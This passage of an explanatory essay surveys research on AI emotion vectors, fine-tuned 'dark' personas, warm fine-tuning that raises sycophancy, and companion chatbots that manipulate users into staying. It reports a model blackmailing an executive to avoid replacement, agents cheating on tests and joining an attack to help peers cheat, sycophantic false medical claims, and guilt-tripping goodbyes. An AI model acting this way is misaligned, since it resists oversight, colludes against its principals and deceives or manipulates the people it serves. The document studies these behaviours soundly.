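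The "loving" vector had a drawback too, because it increased sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. *The Geometry of Yes* reports that "happy" and "calm" were also linked to sycophancy, and that suppressing these positive emotions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. A developer who turned up "calm" to prevent blackmail might therefore make the model more sycophantic.

Emotion vectors also affected which activities the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities. It tended to choose those that activated the "blissful" vector (*r* = .71) and avoid those that activated the "hostile" vector (*r* = −.74), and it ranked helping someone defraud elderly people far below being trusted with something important. An agent attracted to cruelty should find at least some hostile activities appealing, so this is mild evidence that Sonnet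 4.5 isn't such an agent, though its choices had no consequences for it or anyone else.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do in people. Anthropic says that "none of this tells us whether language models actually feel anything". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticises even the functional claim. It points out that an emotion such as fear has no single signature in the human brain, while the patterns in Claude are consistent and discrete. In people and animals, emotions also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas the vectors mainly change what the model writes. The critique is fair, but whatever the "desperate" vector is, turning it up made Alex more likely to blackmail the executive.

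### A different character from 36 answers

Fine-tuning changes a model permanently, whereas steering changes it only while researchers are applying it. Lulla and colleagues found that very little fine-tuning is enough to make a model say it enjoys other people's distress.

In the second part of their study, they trained seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on personality questionnaires. Each training example was a questionnaire item with the most extreme possible answer, such as "I would answer that I strongly agree with that statement". One version of each model learned to answer like an extreme Machiavellian, one like a narcissist, one like a psychopath and one like all three. Four more versions of each learned the opposite answers, which made 56 trained models in all. The Machiavellian training used only 36 items.

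The researchers then gave the models moral dilemmas and questionnaires the models hadn't seen, including the one with separate scales for concern and for enjoying others' distress. In half of the dilemmas, the harmful act was wrong whether judged by rules or by consequences, so there was no good argument for it. The table shows averages for the unmodified models and three of the trained versions. Questionnaire scores run from 1 to 5, and a *low* score in the first column means more enjoyment of distress.

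| Model | Enjoyment scale (reversed) | Cognitive empathy | Plainly harmful acts endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 4.64 | 3.62 | 22.3% |
| Machiavellian | 2.39 | 3.63 | 54.0% |
| Psychopathic | 2.89 | 3.84 | 50.2% |
| Narcissistic | 3.17 | 4.16 | 40.3% |

The versions that Lulla and colleagues call "dark" endorsed 44.3% of the plainly harmful acts. Training also lowered their self-reported concern for people, but their self-reported cognitive empathy, or understanding of people, stayed the same or rose. Writers who compare machines to psychopaths worry about this combination, although here the researchers produced it on purpose.

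The results resemble antisocial people only in some ways, though Lulla and colleagues say they closely mirror them. Narcissistic people in their survey also claimed more cognitive empathy. But in people, enjoyment of distress was most closely tied to psychopathy, while among the models, the Machiavellian versions had the highest enjoyment scores. All the dark versions, including those trained to be psychopaths or narcissists, also scored highest on Machiavellianism. The models may have learned to play a generally nasty character instead of three distinct ones. The enjoyment scores varied about four times as much after training as before, so training probably changed some versions a great deal and others hardly at all.

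It is debatable whether a questionnaire means anything for a language model. A woman who agrees that she enjoys seeing strangers get scared is drawing on her memories of frightened strangers. A model has no such memories, and this one had just been trained on dozens of examples of unpleasant answers to questionnaires. It isn't very surprising that it then gave unpleasant answers to a different questionnaire.

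The dilemmas are better evidence, because the training contained nothing like them. Training on the answers seems to have changed something more general, perhaps which sort of character the model plays, and a questionnaire could be a quick way to find out about that character. A novelist could fill one in for her villain and then write scenes consistent with the answers, without enjoying anyone's distress herself. In the dilemmas, the model only judged whether an act should happen, which doesn't show whether its scores predict what it does. In a game with money at stake, the dark versions told slightly more lies that hurt the other player, 1.44 out of 3 compared with 1.03. But the lies also paid, as they did for the human participants, so they aren't clear evidence of cruelty. Measuring the "loving" and "hostile" vectors in such models before and after training would be a useful check, since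 it wouldn't depend on the models' answers.

How easily the models changed is important, whatever the questionnaires measure. Tagesson and colleagues' short exercises didn't raise people's empathy, while training on 36 answers reversed some models' statements about other people's suffering. The original models had scored very high on concern (4.53 out of 5), but the training still worked. Training can also cause harmful changes by accident. Lulla and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on insecure computer code or wrong answers to trivia questions became hostile or deceptive in conversations about other things.

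### Warm models that get things wrong

Developers more often train models to be kind, which causes a different problem. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people to sound warmer, adding expressions of empathy, informal language and validation while keeping the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and asked them questions with known answers about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

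The warm models made more mistakes than the originals. The paper's abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was smaller, and the size of the increase depended on what else the user said.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
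| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says he is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model tells him it is a sphere, while the model trained to be warm says it is sorry he feels down and agrees that the Earth is flat. Medical mistakes are more serious. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), most models will say that coughing doesn't stop a heart attack, but a warm model may call coughing "an interesting response" and encourage the idea.

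The training hadn't made the models less capable in general. They did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, blunt style, and these made about as many mistakes as the originals or fewer. So fine-tuning alone didn't cause the extra mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed two models to be warm instead of training them. The models again made more mistakes, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

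Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from human writing, where warmth and agreement go together because people often soften the truth to protect a relationship. A model that learns to produce more of one may therefore produce more of the other.

But a person who cared about a sad friend would be especially careful with medical advice, and the warm models got worse when the user was sad. The training taught them to sound concerned but gave them no more reason to look after anyone. Warmth need not make a model unreliable, though, since a model can evidently sound concerned and still contradict someone. When the user in Sofroniew and colleagues' test dismissed weeks of chest pains, Claude's "loving" vector became more active, and Claude began its reply by saying that it needed to be direct and that such pains required proper attention. Training on warm phrasing alone doesn't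 seem to teach a model when to contradict someone.

The problem has also occurred outside experiments. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in Ibrahim's study, because it made the model too flattering and agreeable.

### Chatbots that don't want you to leave

Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer artificial friends and romantic partners, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these chatbots do when someone says goodbye.

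Researchers tested six popular AI companion apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, another AI program played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to a goodbye were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some of the chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, or hinted at a selfie the user might like to see. Others said they existed only for the user, or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies, so companion apps can avoid them.

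It is less clear who is responsible. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters, many of which users create. A character written as a jealous boyfriend might grab someone's arm without the company intending it, though the company may still have little reason to prevent it.

The tactics kept people chatting longer. In an experiment with 1,161 adults, each participant chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got either a polite farewell or a manipulative one. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and left within about 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to say, they sent an average of 3.6 more messages and stayed for about 98 seconds. People stayed out of curiosity or wrote back in anger, not because they were enjoying themselves. Three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative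 message said again that they wanted to go.

Many were also polite about it. When one participant's chatbot said it was afraid of being left alone, the participant assured it that it had been "more than enough". Here the human was the considerate one, and this made it harder to leave, whereas empathy is supposed to protect people from being hurt by whoever feels it.

A delayed goodbye is a small harm compared with what can happen to people in serious distress. De Freitas and colleagues mention earlier research in which a small share of users told their companions about a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful answers. They also mention legal disputes over Chai and Character.ai. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.ai after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. According to her complaint, he told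 the character shortly before his death that he could come home to it, and it lovingly asked him to. A lawsuit can't establish what caused a death. But if her account is accurate, the reply missed what the boy may have meant, though it suited the romance, and its warmth couldn't make up for that failure of cognitive empathy.

### Whether the harm looks like cruelty

Most of these harms served some goal. Blackmail could have saved Alex from replacement, cheating passed the tests, and keeping a user from leaving benefits an app. An agent with a welfare weight of zero would do all of these things, and one that cared only a little might too. The warm models' false answers helped nobody, since there is nothing to gain from telling a sad man that the Earth is flat, but they look more like a bad habit picked up from human conversation than a wish to hurt him.

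Agents that work together can cause harm on a larger scale. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research, found that OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company to help their peers cheat on a test, even though they recognised that the attack was unethical. If anything, this resembles the case of the agent that hurt Boris for Anna's sake.

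One of Anthropic's steering results is harder to explain as the pursuit of a goal. Moderate steering with the "angry" vector made Alex more likely to blackmail the executive, but under strong steering, Alex told the whole company about the affair. This hurt the executive just as badly but gave up Alex's only leverage over him. An indifferent agent would have kept the secret for as long as it was useful, whereas an agent with a negative welfare weight would be expected to give up an advantage to hurt someone.

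Other explanations are possible. Strong steering may disrupt a model's planning so that it fails to account for what it is losing, or an angry Alex might think the staff deserve to know. The researchers also induced the anger themselves. Even so, human writing includes many people who ruin themselves to get revenge, and a model trained on it can apparently behave like them when something triggers that pattern.

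Researchers could test whether a model is attracted to others' suffering by adapting the experiment in which students counted letters in nonsense text for the chance to blast a stranger with noise. Lulla and colleagues' Machiavellian models would be good candidates, since they tended to agree with questionnaire statements about enjoying other people's distress. An experimenter could give one of these models a limited number of steps to complete its own task and let it use some of them to make another player's task harder. Doing so would gain the model nothing, so an indifferent model would save its steps for its own task.
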